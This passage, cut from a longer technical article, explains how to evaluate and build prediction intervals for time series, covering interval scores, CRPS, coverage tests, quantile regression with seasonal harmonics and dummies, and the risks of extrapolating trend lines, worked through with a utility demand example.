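$$\frac{\alpha}{2}(y-l) + \left(1-\frac{\alpha}{2}\right)(y-u) = \frac{\alpha}{2}(u-l) + (y-u),$$

because $y-l$ equals $(u-l)+(y-u)$. Multiplying by 2/α gives the width plus the charge for a miss above. The case of $y$ below the interval is the same with the two ends exchanged. In the numerical example, the lower limit has a loss of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 and the upper limit a loss of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, and 20 × 12 is 240.

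So the two separate regressions together minimise the total interval score over the 72 past months, provided the curves do not cross. Software and papers use different constants. For example, *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) includes a factor of 2 in the quantile score and then divides the sum by α, which gives the same interval score.

The true quantiles also give the best expected score under other scoring rules. Brehmer and Gneiting show that, among these rules, the interval score is the only one, apart from rescaling, that penalizes misses above and below the interval equally and stays the same when one adds the same constant to the forecast and the outcome.

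### Why coverage alone is not enough

Suppose the utility's forecaster reports a range of 0 to 10,000 GWh in nine months out of ten and a range of 0 to 1 GWh in the tenth. The forecasts have 90% coverage but are worthless, because coverage measures only how often the outcome falls inside the interval. It doesn't depend on how wide the intervals are or how far outside them the misses fall.

The interval score deals with this by adding a penalty for misses to the interval's width. Raising the upper limit by 1 GWh adds 1 to the score every month and subtracts 20 in each month when demand is above the limit. This lowers the expected score only if the chance of exceeding the limit is more than 1 in 20. The expected score is therefore lowest when 5% of outcomes lie above the upper limit and 5% below the lower one. Calibration is the agreement between the stated and actual probabilities, and sharpness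 is the narrowness of the forecast.

The penalty has to grow with the size of the miss. If the utility added a flat 60 GWh to the width for every miss, the correct January interval would have an expected score of 66 + 0.1 × 60 = 72. A single-point forecast has no width and almost always misses, so it would get a better (lower) score of 60. Askanazi and colleagues call this kind of failure the Casella paradox. Under the interval score, the single point would have an expected score of about 319, compared with 83 for the correct interval.

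The table shows the score for four intervals for the demand series. Each covers 90% of months on average over the year. The first has the same width all year, and the second comes from the fitted curves with one sine and cosine. The third has the smallest average width possible with 90% coverage over the year. The last uses the true quantiles.

| Interval | Coverage, Nov–Feb | Coverage, Mar–Oct | Average width (GWh) | Average score |
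|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant width | 70% | almost 100% | 41 | 62 |
| Fitted curves | 84% | 93% | 38 | 50 |
| Narrowest on average | 79% | 95% | 33 | 47 |
| True quantiles | 90% | 90% | 35 | 44 |

The narrowest set is narrower because it covers less in winter, when each extra percentage point of coverage adds more GWh of width. Someone who compared only yearly coverage and average width would choose it over the true quantiles. The true quantiles get a better interval score, though, because the narrowest set's winter misses are large.

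The Norwegian grid operator Statnett found differences of this kind on real data when it forecast the flow on power cables between Norway and Denmark. It tested 80% intervals on about 5,600 observations. An interval of constant width covered 80% of outcomes and scored 300. Quantile regression with boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees fitted with the pinball loss, also covered 80% but scored 218. Statnett also scored the cables' physical limits as if they were a forecast. That range covers 100% of outcomes by definition and scored 304, so a constant-width interval with perfect coverage was hardly better than no forecasting model. The test lasted only 58 days, and the flows have hard limits that demand does not, so the size of the gap may differ for other series.

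A model whose coverage is closer to the target can still have a worse score. Bracher and colleagues compared two models that forecast flu in the United States one week ahead during the 2016/17 season. One model's 80% intervals covered 88% of outcomes, and the other's covered all of them. The model with 100% coverage scored better because its intervals were about as wide but better positioned. A survey by Besher, Pathak and colleagues (2026), *Beyond Point Forecasts*, likewise found that calibration, sharpness and accuracy could each favour a different model. Coverage and width are therefore worth reporting alongside the score, which doesn't show on its own why one method did worse.

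### CRPS: scoring the whole distribution

Two quantiles describe only part of a forecast. If the forecaster supplies every quantile, one can add up the pinball losses over all levels between 0 and 1. Doubling the result gives the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = 2\int_0^1 \rho_\tau(y-q_\tau)\,d\tau ,$$

where $F$ is now the forecast distribution and $q_\tau$ its τ-quantile.

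The more common formula compares $F$ directly with the outcome. To get there, think of each pinball loss as a charge for every point $x$ between the quantile and the outcome, at a rate of τ if the quantile is below the outcome and 1−τ if it is above. Then fix a point $x$ and collect the charges from all levels. If $x$ is below the outcome, it lies between the two whenever $q_\tau$ is below $x$, which means for levels up to $F(x)$. The total charge at $x$ is

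$$\int_0^{F(x)} \tau\,d\tau = \frac{F(x)^2}{2}.$$

If $x$ is above the outcome, the levels from $F(x)$ to 1 contribute, and their total is $(1-F(x))^2/2$. Adding up over all $x$ and doubling,

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{y} F(x)^2\,dx + \int_y^{\infty} (1-F(x))^2\,dx .$$

CRPS is in the units of the data. For a single-number forecast, CRPS equals the absolute error, so it puts point forecasts and full distributions on the same scale. For January demand, the best point forecast has an average absolute error of 16.0 GWh, and the correct distribution has an average CRPS of 11.3 GWh.

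When a forecast has only a limited number of quantiles, the weighted interval score approximates CRPS by averaging the pinball losses at those levels. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions in the United States, asked for a median and 11 intervals, or 23 quantiles. When Bracher and colleagues applied this approximation to 26 flu models, it agreed almost perfectly with CRPS. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) uses the same 11 levels for epidemic forecasts. The utility has only two quantiles, far too few for a good approximation, so the interval score suits it better.

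These scores depend on how far the forecast was from the outcome, whereas the logarithmic score, a common alternative, depends only on the probability the forecast assigned to that outcome. Bracher and colleagues imagine two forecasts of hospital beds needed, with means of 60 and 80, when the true number is 190. The lower forecast gets the better logarithmic score because its tail is slightly heavier, but the higher one gets the better weighted interval score because its quantiles were closer to 190. Closeness usually matters most for planning beds or power stations, but a forecaster who wants to penalize overconfidence severely might choose the logarithmic score.

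### Testing on successive forecast dates

Fitting the model sets the share of past observations below each curve, so a fair test of coverage needs new observations. It also has to repeat what the forecaster would have done at the time. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025) do this for US unemployment in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*. They fit the model only to data from before the forecast date, make the forecast, then move the date forward and repeat. They do not reproduce later revisions to the data, which a stricter test would have to do.

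The utility could fit its curves to the first 36 months, forecast up to 24 months ahead, then add month 37, refit and forecast again, and so on. By month 71 it would have 36 forecasts at a horizon of one month but only 13 at a horizon of 24 months. Five of those 13 are for months from November to February. The utility should report coverage by horizon and by season separately, because six years is too little data to split coverage by both at once.

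Scores also need to be examined separately for each horizon. Bracher and colleagues warn that scores are often larger and more variable at long horizons, so those horizons can dominate an overall average.

Probabl's *Computing prediction intervals using quantile regression* uses a longer electricity record to test boosted trees that forecast the 5% and 95% quantiles of hourly load 24 hours ahead. It tests them on five successive 24-week periods, each starting a week after the training data ends. The intervals covered 77% of the actual loads overall instead of 90%. Coverage ranged from 71% to 81% across the five periods, so one unusual half-year cannot explain the shortfall. Probabl also reports lower coverage when load was very low or very high, but it groups the hours by actual load, which is misleading for the same reason as grouping them by actual price.

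### How precisely can coverage be measured?

If an interval's true coverage is $p$ and hits are independent, the observed coverage over $n$ periods has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

For 24 months and $p = 0.9$, the standard error of the observed coverage is 6.1 percentage points, so an observed coverage of 84% is unsurprising. For the 13 forecasts at the longest horizon, the standard error is 8.3 points. Reducing it to one point would take 900 months, or 75 years.

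Misses that come together make the measurement less precise, because each one repeats some of the information in the last. If $\rho_k$ is the correlation between hits $k$ months apart, the variance is multiplied by

$$1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\rho_k .$$

Suppose the correlation between neighbouring months is 0.5 and halves with each further month of separation. The factor for 24 months is then about 2.8, which raises the standard error to 10.3 points and makes the 24 months equivalent to only about eight or nine independent ones.

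Even in the demand series, where the noise is independent, misses can be dependent because all 24 forecasts made on one date come from the same fitted curves. If the estimated trend is too flat, the values for many of the later months can fall outside their intervals on the same side. Testing on overlapping dates adds more dependence, since each forecast uses most of the same data as the one before.

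Comparing two methods on their scores runs into the same difficulty. A single miss of 10 GWh adds 200 to one month's interval score and about 8 to the average over 24 months, which is more than the gap between the fitted curves and the true quantiles in the table. The usual choice is the Diebold–Mariano test, which checks whether the average difference in score across dates is zero, allowing for correlation over time. *Testing the Tests* compares it in simulations with simpler methods such as Student's t-test, which ignores that correlation. According to Bracher and colleagues, the Diebold–Mariano test has no widely accepted extension to many series at once, and forecasts at several horizons raise a similar problem.

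### Misses that come in runs

Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, complained that most researchers tested only whether overall coverage was correct, even when the spread of errors clearly changed over time. For one-step forecasts, a good interval should miss with probability α, whatever happened before. If a miss last month makes a miss this month more likely, the forecaster has failed to use available information.

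Christoffersen's approach tests the number of misses and their order separately. For $x$ misses in $n$ periods, the test of the number compares the likelihood of the observed miss rate with that of the promised rate:

$$\mathrm{LR} = 2\left[x\ln\frac{x/n}{\alpha} + (n-x)\ln\frac{1-x/n}{1-\alpha}\right].$$

In large samples, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time if the interval is correct. With five misses in 24 months, the statistic is 2.5, so the test does not reject 90% coverage even though only 79% of outcomes fell inside the interval. It rejects with six or more misses, or with none. The 5% figure is inaccurate for a sample of only 24 months, where the test would reject an interval with exactly 90% coverage about 11% of the time.

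The test of order compares the estimated chance of a miss after a hit with the estimated chance of a miss after a miss. If the five misses are consecutive and fall in the middle of the two years, the estimates are 1 in 18 and 4 in 5. The statistic is then 11.4, far above 3.84, so the intervals fail the test. If no two of the five misses are adjacent, the statistic is about 2.8 and the intervals pass.

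At longer horizons, some clustering is legitimate. Askanazi and colleagues note that even the best possible $h$-period-ahead forecasts can have hits that depend on each other up to $h-1$ periods apart. For example, an unforeseeable shock in March that lasts for months will affect the accuracy of all the forecasts for those months that were made before March.

Seasonality causes a different problem. Clements and Taylor (2003), in *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, show that Christoffersen's test of order is inappropriate when the spread of a series varies periodically, as it does over the trading day in the stock-index futures they study. They instead use a modified version and a regression-based test, and reach different conclusions about some models. With monthly data, if an interval were too narrow only in January, its misses would be twelve months apart,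 and a test that looks one month back would not detect the problem. The utility could instead regress an indicator for misses on a dummy for winter, although with two winters of data this would detect only a large difference.

Tests of exact coverage also fail for small counts, such as daily sales of a slow-selling product. Brehmer and Gneiting give the example of a quantity that equals 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. Four 80% intervals are correct, and their coverage ranges from 80% to 100%. With enough data, a coverage test would reject some of them, even though all four have the same expected interval score.

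### One month or the whole path

All of these tests assess each month's interval separately. As Chatfield warned, 24 monthly intervals at 90% do not contain the whole two-year path 90% of the time. If the months are independent, the chance is only 8%, and the chance that demand exceeds its 95% upper limit in at least one month is $1-0.95^{24}$, or 71%. A utility that treats those upper limits as the most it will have to supply over the two years will probably be wrong.

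Dependence between months changes the 8%, but the chance that the whole path falls inside cannot exceed 90%, because the first month alone has only a 90% chance of falling inside. It would reach 90% only if the months always fell inside or outside their intervals together.

If the months are independent, each interval needs a level of $0.9^{1/24}$, or 99.56%, to cover the whole path 90% of the time. Its ends are 2.85 standard deviations from the centre instead of 1.64, so the January interval widens from 66 to 114 GWh. If the dependence is unknown, the utility can divide the allowed 10% chance of a miss equally among the 24 months. The chance of at least one miss is at most the sum of the separate chances, so the path is covered at least 90% of the time, provided each monthly interval has its stated level. These intervals are barely wider than those for independent months.

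Quantile regression cannot supply such limits from the utility's data, because the lower one would be the 0.2% quantile and only about 0.16 of 72 observations would be expected to fall below it. The utility would have to assume a shape for the tails or simulate many complete paths from a model of how the months are related. It could also use simulated paths to estimate things that separate intervals can't show, such as how high the peak of the next two winters might be. Bracher and colleagues make the same point about hospitals, where forecasts for individual weeks often give a poor picture of peak demand over a longer period.

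## How are trend, seasonal harmonics and calendar dummies put into the model?

A time-only model uses nothing but the date, so the forecaster knows the value of every regressor for every future month. For a monthly series, the conditional quantile at level τ is

$$Q_\tau(y_t) = \beta_0(\tau) + \beta_1(\tau)\,t + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\gamma_k(\tau)\cos\frac{2\pi k(t-1)}{12} + \delta_k(\tau)\sin\frac{2\pi k(t-1)}{12}\right] + \sum_j \theta_j(\tau)\,D_{j,t} .$$

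The first two terms are an intercept and a straight-line trend. The sines and cosines are the harmonics. The pair with $k=1$ repeats once a year, the pair with $k=2$ repeats twice a year, and so on. Each $D_{j,t}$ is a calendar dummy, equal to 1 in certain months and 0 in the others.

A harmonic needs both a sine and a cosine so that its peak can fall at any time of year. The two add up to a single wave, and their coefficients together set its height and the date of its peak. The model is still linear in its coefficients, so it can still be fitted by linear programming.

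### The regressors for two months

Suppose the utility knows that cold spells make winter demand erratic. It adds to its four-coefficient model a dummy equal to 1 from November to February. The regressors for two of its 72 months are then:

| Month | Intercept | $t$ | Cosine | Sine | Winter dummy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, year 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| May, year 2 | 1 | 17 | −0.50 | 0.87 | 0 |

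May of the second year is month 17, which is 16 months after the first January. That is one and a third turns of the yearly cycle, so its cosine and sine are −0.50 and 0.87. The 72 rows form a design matrix with five columns. The utility uses the same matrix for the 5% and the 95% curve and changes only τ.

The forecast for the next January is the sum of the entries in the row for month 73, (1, 73, 1, 0, 1), each multiplied by its coefficient. A model that included temperature would be harder to use because future temperatures are unknown, whereas future harmonics are easy to compute. OTexts' *Complex seasonality* fits half-hourly demand in Victoria with harmonics, a working-day dummy and temperature, and its forecast repeats the temperatures of the last two days.

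### What it means for a coefficient to depend on τ

The formula for demand gives the correct coefficients of the five-column model:

| Coefficient | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 490.1 | 500 | 509.9 |
| Month number | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Sine | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Winter dummy | −23.0 | 0 | 23.0 |

The lower limit for the next January is 490.1 + 73 + 40 − 23.0, or about 580 GWh, which is the correct 5% quantile.

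The trend and the cosine have the same coefficients at every level, so they move the whole distribution up or down without changing its spread. Koenker calls this a location shift. The winter dummy has no effect on the median but moves the two limits apart. The interval's width is the difference between the two columns of coefficients applied to the same row, which gives 19.7 GWh from March to October and 19.7 + 46.1 = 65.8 GWh from November to February.

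Without the dummy, the harmonics have to account for the seasonal change in the interval's width. In the four-coefficient model fitted to unlimited data, the cosine's coefficient is 28.8 at the 5% level and 51.2 at the 95% level. The interval is 37.6 GWh wide on average, and the difference between the two coefficients widens it by 22.4 GWh in January and narrows it by 22.4 GWh in July.

Unequal slopes change the width over the years instead. If the 5% curve rose by 0.9 GWh a month and the 95% curve by 1.1, the interval would widen by 2.4 GWh a year. This would make sense for a utility whose errors grow with its demand, but a difference of that size could also be chance. If the noise had a standard deviation of 12.5 GWh all year, the large-sample formula would give the difference between the two slopes a standard error of about 0.2 GWh a month. By month 96, the last one the utility needs,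 an error of that size would change the width by about 12 GWh. (Extending a fitted trend has other dangers, which are the subject of the next section.)

A slope of 1.1 at the 95% level means that the threshold that demand exceeds in one month out of twenty rises by 1.1 GWh a month. It does not mean that months with high demand grow faster than others, because different months may exceed the threshold each time.

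Separate slopes can also make the two curves cross. Suppose the lower curve rises 0.4 GWh a month faster than the upper one. A summer interval that is 20 GWh wide in the middle of the data would shrink to zero 50 months later, during the second year of the forecast. The simplest remedy is to sort the fitted quantiles for each date, as Haben and Giasemidis (2016) did with 99 quantiles of hourly electricity load in *A hybrid model of kernel density estimation and quantile regression*. Another is to fit all the quantiles together and require them to be in order. In a purely seasonal model, imposing that order over one full cycle keeps the curves in order at every future date, but if the model includes a trend, curves that are in order throughout the data can still cross later.

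### Harmonics or month dummies

Instead of harmonics, the utility could use monthly dummies. With an intercept, the model needs only 11 dummies for the 12 months, since the intercept represents the month left out. The textbook section *Some useful predictors* calls adding a twelfth the "dummy variable trap". With all 12, adding 1 to the intercept and subtracting 1 from every dummy's coefficient gives exactly the same fit, so the data cannot determine the coefficients.

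Each month's coefficient is the difference between that month's quantile and the omitted month's. If the utility omits July and ignores the trend, the true January coefficient is 80 at the median, 57 at the 5% level and 103 at the 95% level. Omitting a different month would change the coefficients but not the fitted quantiles.

If the model contains all 12 dummies and nothing else, the total loss splits into 12 separate sums:

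$$\sum_{t=1}^{72}\rho_\tau\big(y_t-\theta_{m(t)}\big) = \sum_{m=1}^{12}\ \sum_{t\,\text{in month}\,m}\rho_\tau(y_t-\theta_m),$$

where $m(t)$ is the calendar month of observation $t$. Each inner sum contains only one coefficient, and the number that minimises it is the sample quantile of that month's observations. Koenker makes the same point about a dummy that separates treated from untreated people. With least squares, the same regressors give the average of each month, as in SAS's *Seasonal Dummies*.

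The utility can learn little from one month at a time. It has only six Januaries, and the 5% and 95% sample quantiles of six numbers are the smallest and the largest. If there were no trend, the next January would be equally likely to take any rank among the seven, and it would fall outside the interval if it were the highest or the lowest. The supposed 90% interval would therefore cover only 5/7 of outcomes, or 71%.

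Adding a trend to the dummies doesn't solve this problem. The utility can still move the fitted curve up or down for one calendar month alone, so the argument about shifting a fit applies to each month separately. At most 6 × 0.05 = 0.3 of the six Januaries can lie below the 5% curve, so none can. The same is true of every other month, so all 72 observations lie on or above the curve. The total loss is then τ times the sum of their distances from the curve, and the same curve minimises this sum for every τ below 1/6. The utility would therefore get identical limits for 70%, 90% and 98% intervals.

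Harmonics avoid this by using fewer coefficients, which makes neighbouring months share information. One pair uses two coefficients and five pairs use ten. A sixth pair adds only one more, because its sine is zero in every month. The total is then 11, the same as the number of dummies, and the two sets of regressors can produce exactly the same fitted values. *Some useful predictors* shows this with a regression for the mean of Australian quarterly beer production. The estimated trend is −0.34 megalitres a quarter and the residual standard error is 12.2 with either three quarterly dummies or the maximum number of harmonics. The equivalence also holds for quantile regression because the pinball loss depends only on the fitted values.

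Over whole years the sine and cosine columns are orthogonal, so in a purely seasonal model least squares can compute each coefficient separately, and adding another pair leaves the earlier ones unchanged (Pollock, *Time Series and Forecasting*). Quantile regression has no separate formula for each coefficient, and adding a pair usually changes all the others.

With few harmonics, the fitted quantiles also change gradually over the year. *Quantile Fourier regressions for decision making under uncertainty* (Khojaste, Pritchard and Zakeri, 2024) uses harmonics to avoid sudden changes between months. It fits the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of weekly inflow to a New Zealand hydropower system, each with its own harmonic coefficients. If each month had a constant distribution instead, the distribution would jump at midnight on the last day of the month, and a program that sets water releases would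 respond to a jump that does not occur in the river's inflow. The paper calls this a month-end effect. It does not arise for monthly totals like the utility's, which have no days within the month to smooth.

### Dummies for seasons and holidays

The same limit applies to any group of observations that has its own dummy, so at most a share τ of the group can lie below the curve. The winter dummy covers 24 of the utility's months, so at most one of them can fall below the 5% curve, and at most two of the other 48 can. The four-coefficient model has no such limit for winter.

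Dummies for rare events are unreliable at extreme quantile levels. If a holiday occurs fewer than 20 times in the data, none of its observations can lie below the 5% curve, so its lower limit depends on the single lowest observation after allowing for the other regressors. A dummy for one unusual month makes the curve pass exactly through that month at every level, so the fitted interval there has zero width.

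Holiday dummies also add many regressors. The example in LinkedIn's *Simple Forecast* models the logarithm of daily views of a Wikipedia page with a dummy for each major holiday and four more for the two days before and the two days after it. It also has weekday dummies, with Monday left out, and trend terms that vary by weekday. In total, the model has 280 regressors for 2,964 days. That may be enough data for least squares, which the example uses. But a quantile regression at the 5% level would have about 0.5 expected observations below the curve per coefficient, far fewer than the 15 to 20 that the rule of thumb for reliable standard errors requires.

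In monthly data, most holidays, such as Christmas, need no dummy because they fall in the same month every year and the seasonal terms already include their effect. Easter needs one because it can fall in March or April. *Some useful predictors* sets the dummy to 1 in the month Easter falls in, and splits the 1 between the two months if the holiday starts in March and ends in April. The number of working days in the month is also a useful regressor, and the utility can look it up years ahead.

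### How many harmonics?

A common way to choose $K$ is to fit the model with each possible number of pairs and compare the fits using a criterion such as the AICc, which combines a measure of fit with a penalty for each parameter. OTexts' *Dynamic harmonic regression* applies this method to monthly spending on eating out in Australia. The AICc is lowest at $K=5$ and improves sharply between four pairs and five, so the seasonal pattern is far from a simple wave. For long seasonal periods, *Complex seasonality* says that the AICc tends to select too many terms. For the Victorian data it chooses the numbers by judgement instead: 10 pairs for the day, 5 for the week and 3 for the year.

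Both examples choose $K$ for the average, but the limits of an interval may need more pairs. In the demand series, one pair describes the median exactly. Without the winter dummy, the true 5% and 95% quantiles need five pairs, because reproducing a sudden change in spread takes several waves of different lengths. A utility that chose $K$ from average demand would use only one pair and get the limits wrong.

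However, five pairs and a trend make 12 coefficients, which is a lot for a 5% curve fitted to 72 observations, so a curve of the right form may well predict worse than a simpler one. The winter dummy replaces the four extra pairs and needs one coefficient instead of eight, but the utility has to know when the erratic season begins and ends.

A more direct method is to choose the $K$ with the lowest pinball loss on months not used in the fit. The best $K$ can differ between levels, and Khojaste and colleagues allow each quantile its own set of harmonics. With six years of data, the differences in loss will often be too small to separate $K=1$ from $K=2$ at the 5% level, and the smaller model is then safer.

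### Penalising roughness

Instead of choosing a number of harmonics, one can include many and charge for using them. The fitted coefficients then minimise

$$\sum_{t}\rho_\tau(y_t-\hat q_t) + \lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}k^2\left(\gamma_k^2+\delta_k^2\right),$$

where $\hat q_t$ is the fitted quantile and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The factor $k^2$ comes from the slope of the seasonal curve. A wave that repeats $k$ times a year is $k$ times as steep as a yearly wave of the same height, so its average squared slope is $k^2$ times as large. A wave that repeats three times a year costs nine times as much as a yearly one.

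With λ = 0 this is ordinary quantile regression. As λ increases, the seasonal curve flattens, and the shortest waves shrink first. To reproduce the sudden change in spread in the demand series, the true 5% curve needs a second harmonic with a height of 6.6 GWh, a fourth of 3.8 and a fifth of 3.4. Squaring these heights and multiplying by $k^2$ gives penalties of 177, 236 and 296. The two smallest waves are penalized most, so the penalty rounds off the jump in November before it does much to the slower changes. This helps if most jumps in the data are noise, but it is harmful here because the November jump is real.

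Ogut, Meyers and Boyd (2023), in *PV Fleet Modeling via Smooth Periodic Gaussian Copula*, applied such a penalty to the output of six solar power systems in southern California, recorded every 15 minutes for a month. They fitted 11 quantiles together as smooth daily curves and required them to stay in order. They chose λ by cross-validation, which means fitting the model to part of the data and scoring it on the rest. An interval of constant width would miss two features of the fitted quantiles. They all fall to zero at night, and around noon the upper ones lie close together while the lower ones are spread out, because clouds can cut output far below the level of a clear day but nothing can raise it much above that level.

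A squared penalty turns the linear program into a quadratic one, which is still convex. Koenker has instead used penalties based on absolute values, which keep the problem linear. There are several ways to choose the weight of these penalties, and Koenker sees no consensus on which is best.

### Letting the daily shape vary over the year

Hourly demand has daily, weekly and yearly patterns that affect each other. In Rhode Island, winter days have a morning peak and an afternoon peak, while summer days have a single broad peak in the early afternoon. Adding a yearly wave to a daily one can't reproduce this, because the yearly wave raises or lowers the whole day's demand without changing its shape.

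Multiplying the two waves can. Suppose the size of a daily wave is itself a yearly curve, with $t$ now in hours:

$$\left[a+b\cos\frac{2\pi t}{8766}\right]\cos\frac{2\pi t}{24} = a\cos\frac{2\pi t}{24} + b\cos\frac{2\pi t}{8766}\cos\frac{2\pi t}{24}.$$

If $a$ is 100 and $b$ is 20, the daily wave has a height of 120 at one time of year and 80 six months later. The product on the right, called a cross term, is another column of the design matrix, so the model is still linear in $a$ and $b$.

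In *Interpretable Net Load Forecasting Using Smooth Multiperiodic Features*, Ogut, Meyers and Boyd (2024) use two yearly, three weekly and four daily sine-cosine pairs, which gives 18 terms. They also multiply each yearly term by each weekly one, which adds 4 × 6 = 24 products. Yearly by daily adds 32 and weekly by daily adds 48, for a total of 122 regressors. A roughness penalty, with a separate weight for each of the three periods, shrinks the coefficients.

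They present cross terms between periods as a new idea, but Ziel (2018), in *Quantile Regression for Qualifying Match of GEFCom2017 Probabilistic Load Forecasting*, had already multiplied weekday dummies by yearly harmonics to forecast load in New England, including Rhode Island. Ziel fitted a separate model for each hour, with 46 coefficients: 7 for the weekdays, 28 for their products with two yearly pairs, and 11 for smooth curves that each cover part of the year. A twelfth curve would have been redundant given the weekday dummies, as in the dummy variable trap. Ziel advises using fewer yearly terms in the products than in the rest of the model.

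### The Rhode Island study

Ogut and colleagues fitted their 2024 model to hourly load for the whole state from 2020 and 2021 (17,544 hours) and tested it on 2022 (8,760 hours). Each forecast covers the next 24 hours and uses the load from the previous 72 hours and the 122 time regressors. Every combination of horizon and quantile level has its own equation with 195 coefficients. The baseline forecast uses the quantiles of the load at the same hour of the day over the last 30 days.

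| Model | CRPS | Average absolute error of the median |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling baseline | 24.8 | 70.4 |
| Time features alone | 26.1 | 68.6 |
| Past values alone | 20.8 | 43.3 |
| Both, without cross terms | 14.5 | 41.2 |
| Both, with cross terms | 13.1 | 37.1 |

The 122 time features alone had a worse CRPS than the baseline, although their median forecast was slightly more accurate. The model's lack of a trend term probably explains little of the gap in CRPS, since median load rose by only about 7 between the two periods. A more likely reason is that the baseline adapts to the last 30 days, including any unusual weather, while the time features give the same forecast for a date regardless of recent conditions.

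The time features were much more useful in combination with past values. Adding them without cross terms reduced the median's error by only 5% but CRPS by 30%. Past values alone predict the level of tomorrow's demand well but apparently predict its uncertainty poorly, since that depends on the hour and the season. Adding the cross terms reduced both measures by about another 10%.

The study is good evidence for combining the two kinds of regressor, but weaker evidence about prediction intervals. Ogut and colleagues did not report coverage, so a reader can't tell whether the band from the 2% to the 98% quantile contained 96% of the hours. The results come from one state and one test year. Ogut and colleagues set the penalties by holding out a random 30% of the hours from 2020 and 2021. Load changes little from one hour to the next, so the held-out hours closely resembled their neighbours in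 the fitting data, which can make too weak a penalty look good.

The paper gives load in kilowatt-hours, but a median of about 850 for a whole state must be in megawatt-hours. The second line of its formula for the pinball loss has a sign error, which would make the loss negative whenever the forecast is too high. The CRPS figures seem to omit the usual factor of two, because for three of the five models they are about 35% of the absolute error, whereas the ratio for a correctly forecast normal distribution is about 71%. None of this affects the ranking of the models.

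The poor result for time features alone applies to forecasts one day ahead, where recent load is very informative. One of Haben and Giasemidis's models for forecasting a month of hourly load was a quantile regression on time features alone, with a trend and two yearly sine-cosine pairs. It did well more than a week ahead, so for two rounds of a forecasting competition they used it from the eighth day onwards and other methods before that. Ziel left out past values altogether, arguing that they are little help in predicting load a month or more later. Ziel's model had a lower pinball loss than the competition's benchmark in 54 of 60 comparisons.

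The utility's horizons of 1 to 24 months are closer to Ziel's than to a single day, so a time-only model is a reasonable choice. But Ziel estimated the trend from a moving average over about a year and assumed that its median would stay at the latest value, rather than extending a straight line into the future.

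## What goes wrong when fitted trend lines are extended into the future?

A trend line has to fit only the months in the data, but the forecast depends on where the line goes afterwards. Ziel avoided this problem by holding the trend at its latest value. Most time-only models extend the fitted lines instead, so any difference between the slopes of the upper and lower limits changes the interval's width more with every month of the forecast.

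### Two lines with different slopes must cross

Let the lower limit be $a_L + b_L t$ and the upper limit $a_U + b_U t$. The width of the interval is

$$w(t) = (a_U - a_L) + (b_U - b_L)\,t ,$$

which is also a straight line. If the slopes are equal, the width never changes. If they differ, the width is zero at exactly one date,

$$t^* = \frac{a_U - a_L}{b_L - b_U},$$

and negative on one side of it. If the limits are in the right order throughout the data, they cross in the future when the lower line is steeper, and in the past when the upper line is steeper.

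Suppose the utility also forecasts demand in a small district, where demand has a trend but no seasonal pattern. From 72 months of data, it gets a 5% line of $80 + 1.2t$ and a 95% line of $120 + 0.8t$.

| Month | 5% line (GWh) | 95% line (GWh) | Width (GWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.2 | 120.8 | 39.6 |
| 72 | 166.4 | 177.6 | 11.2 |
| 96 | 195.2 | 196.8 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 200.0 | 200.0 | 0.0 |
| 110 | 212.0 | 208.0 | −4.0 |

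After month 100 the "lower" limit is above the "upper" one, so no outcome can fall between them. The forecast is poor long before that. If demand really did become less variable over the six years, but its variability stays constant from month 72 on and the noise is normally distributed, the interval covers 65% of outcomes at month 84 and 19% at month 96. The utility needs no forecasts beyond month 96, so checking whether the limits cross would not reveal the problem.

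Slopes this far apart are unlikely to arise by chance if the months are independent. If the spread is constant and equal to the average distance between the lines, the large-sample formula gives a standard error of about 0.13 GWh a month for the difference in slopes, which is a third of the 0.4 difference in the example. However, the formula is only a rough guide at the 5% level, and errors that persist from month to month make large differences more common.

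Now suppose the lines are $90 + 0.8t$ and $110 + 1.2t$. They cross at month −50, which is harmless, but they keep moving apart after that. The interval is 48.8 GWh wide at month 72 and 58.4 GWh at month 96. It widens only because the model extends a past increase in spread at the same rate, though on a graph the widening can look like an allowance for the greater uncertainty of distant forecasts. The extrapolation is wrong if the spread grew only because of a few turbulent months near the end of the data.

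Lines that wrongly converge produce much worse intervals than lines that wrongly diverge. If the spread stays at its month-72 level, the diverging lines cover 95% of outcomes at month 96, and their expected interval score is only 4% worse than the correct interval's. The converging lines' expected score is almost three times the correct interval's.

### Fitted quantiles are in order only at the average date

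Linear quantile regression does guarantee that the fitted quantiles are in the right order at one point, the average of the regressors, $\bar{x}$. Koenker and Xiao (2006) cite this 1982 result of Bassett and Koenker in *Quantile autoregression*.

The proof is short. The pinball loss can be rewritten as $\tfrac12|u| + (\tau - \tfrac12)u$, so the total loss for coefficients $b$ is

$$\tfrac12\sum_i |y_i - x_i'b| + n\left(\tau - \tfrac12\right)(\bar{y} - \bar{x}'b).$$

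Let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the best coefficients at levels $\tau_1 < \tau_2$. At level $\tau_1$, $b_1$ has a loss no greater than that of $b_2$, and at level $\tau_2$ the reverse is true. Adding these two inequalities cancels the absolute values and leaves

$$(\tau_2 - \tau_1)(\bar{x}'b_2 - \bar{x}'b_1) \ge 0 ,$$

so the higher quantile is at least as high as the lower one at $\bar{x}$.

For the district, $\bar{x}$ corresponds to month 36.5, the middle of the data. The result is even less useful for the model with harmonics. The sine and cosine both average zero over six whole years, but they are never both zero in the same month, so the guarantee does not apply to any month.

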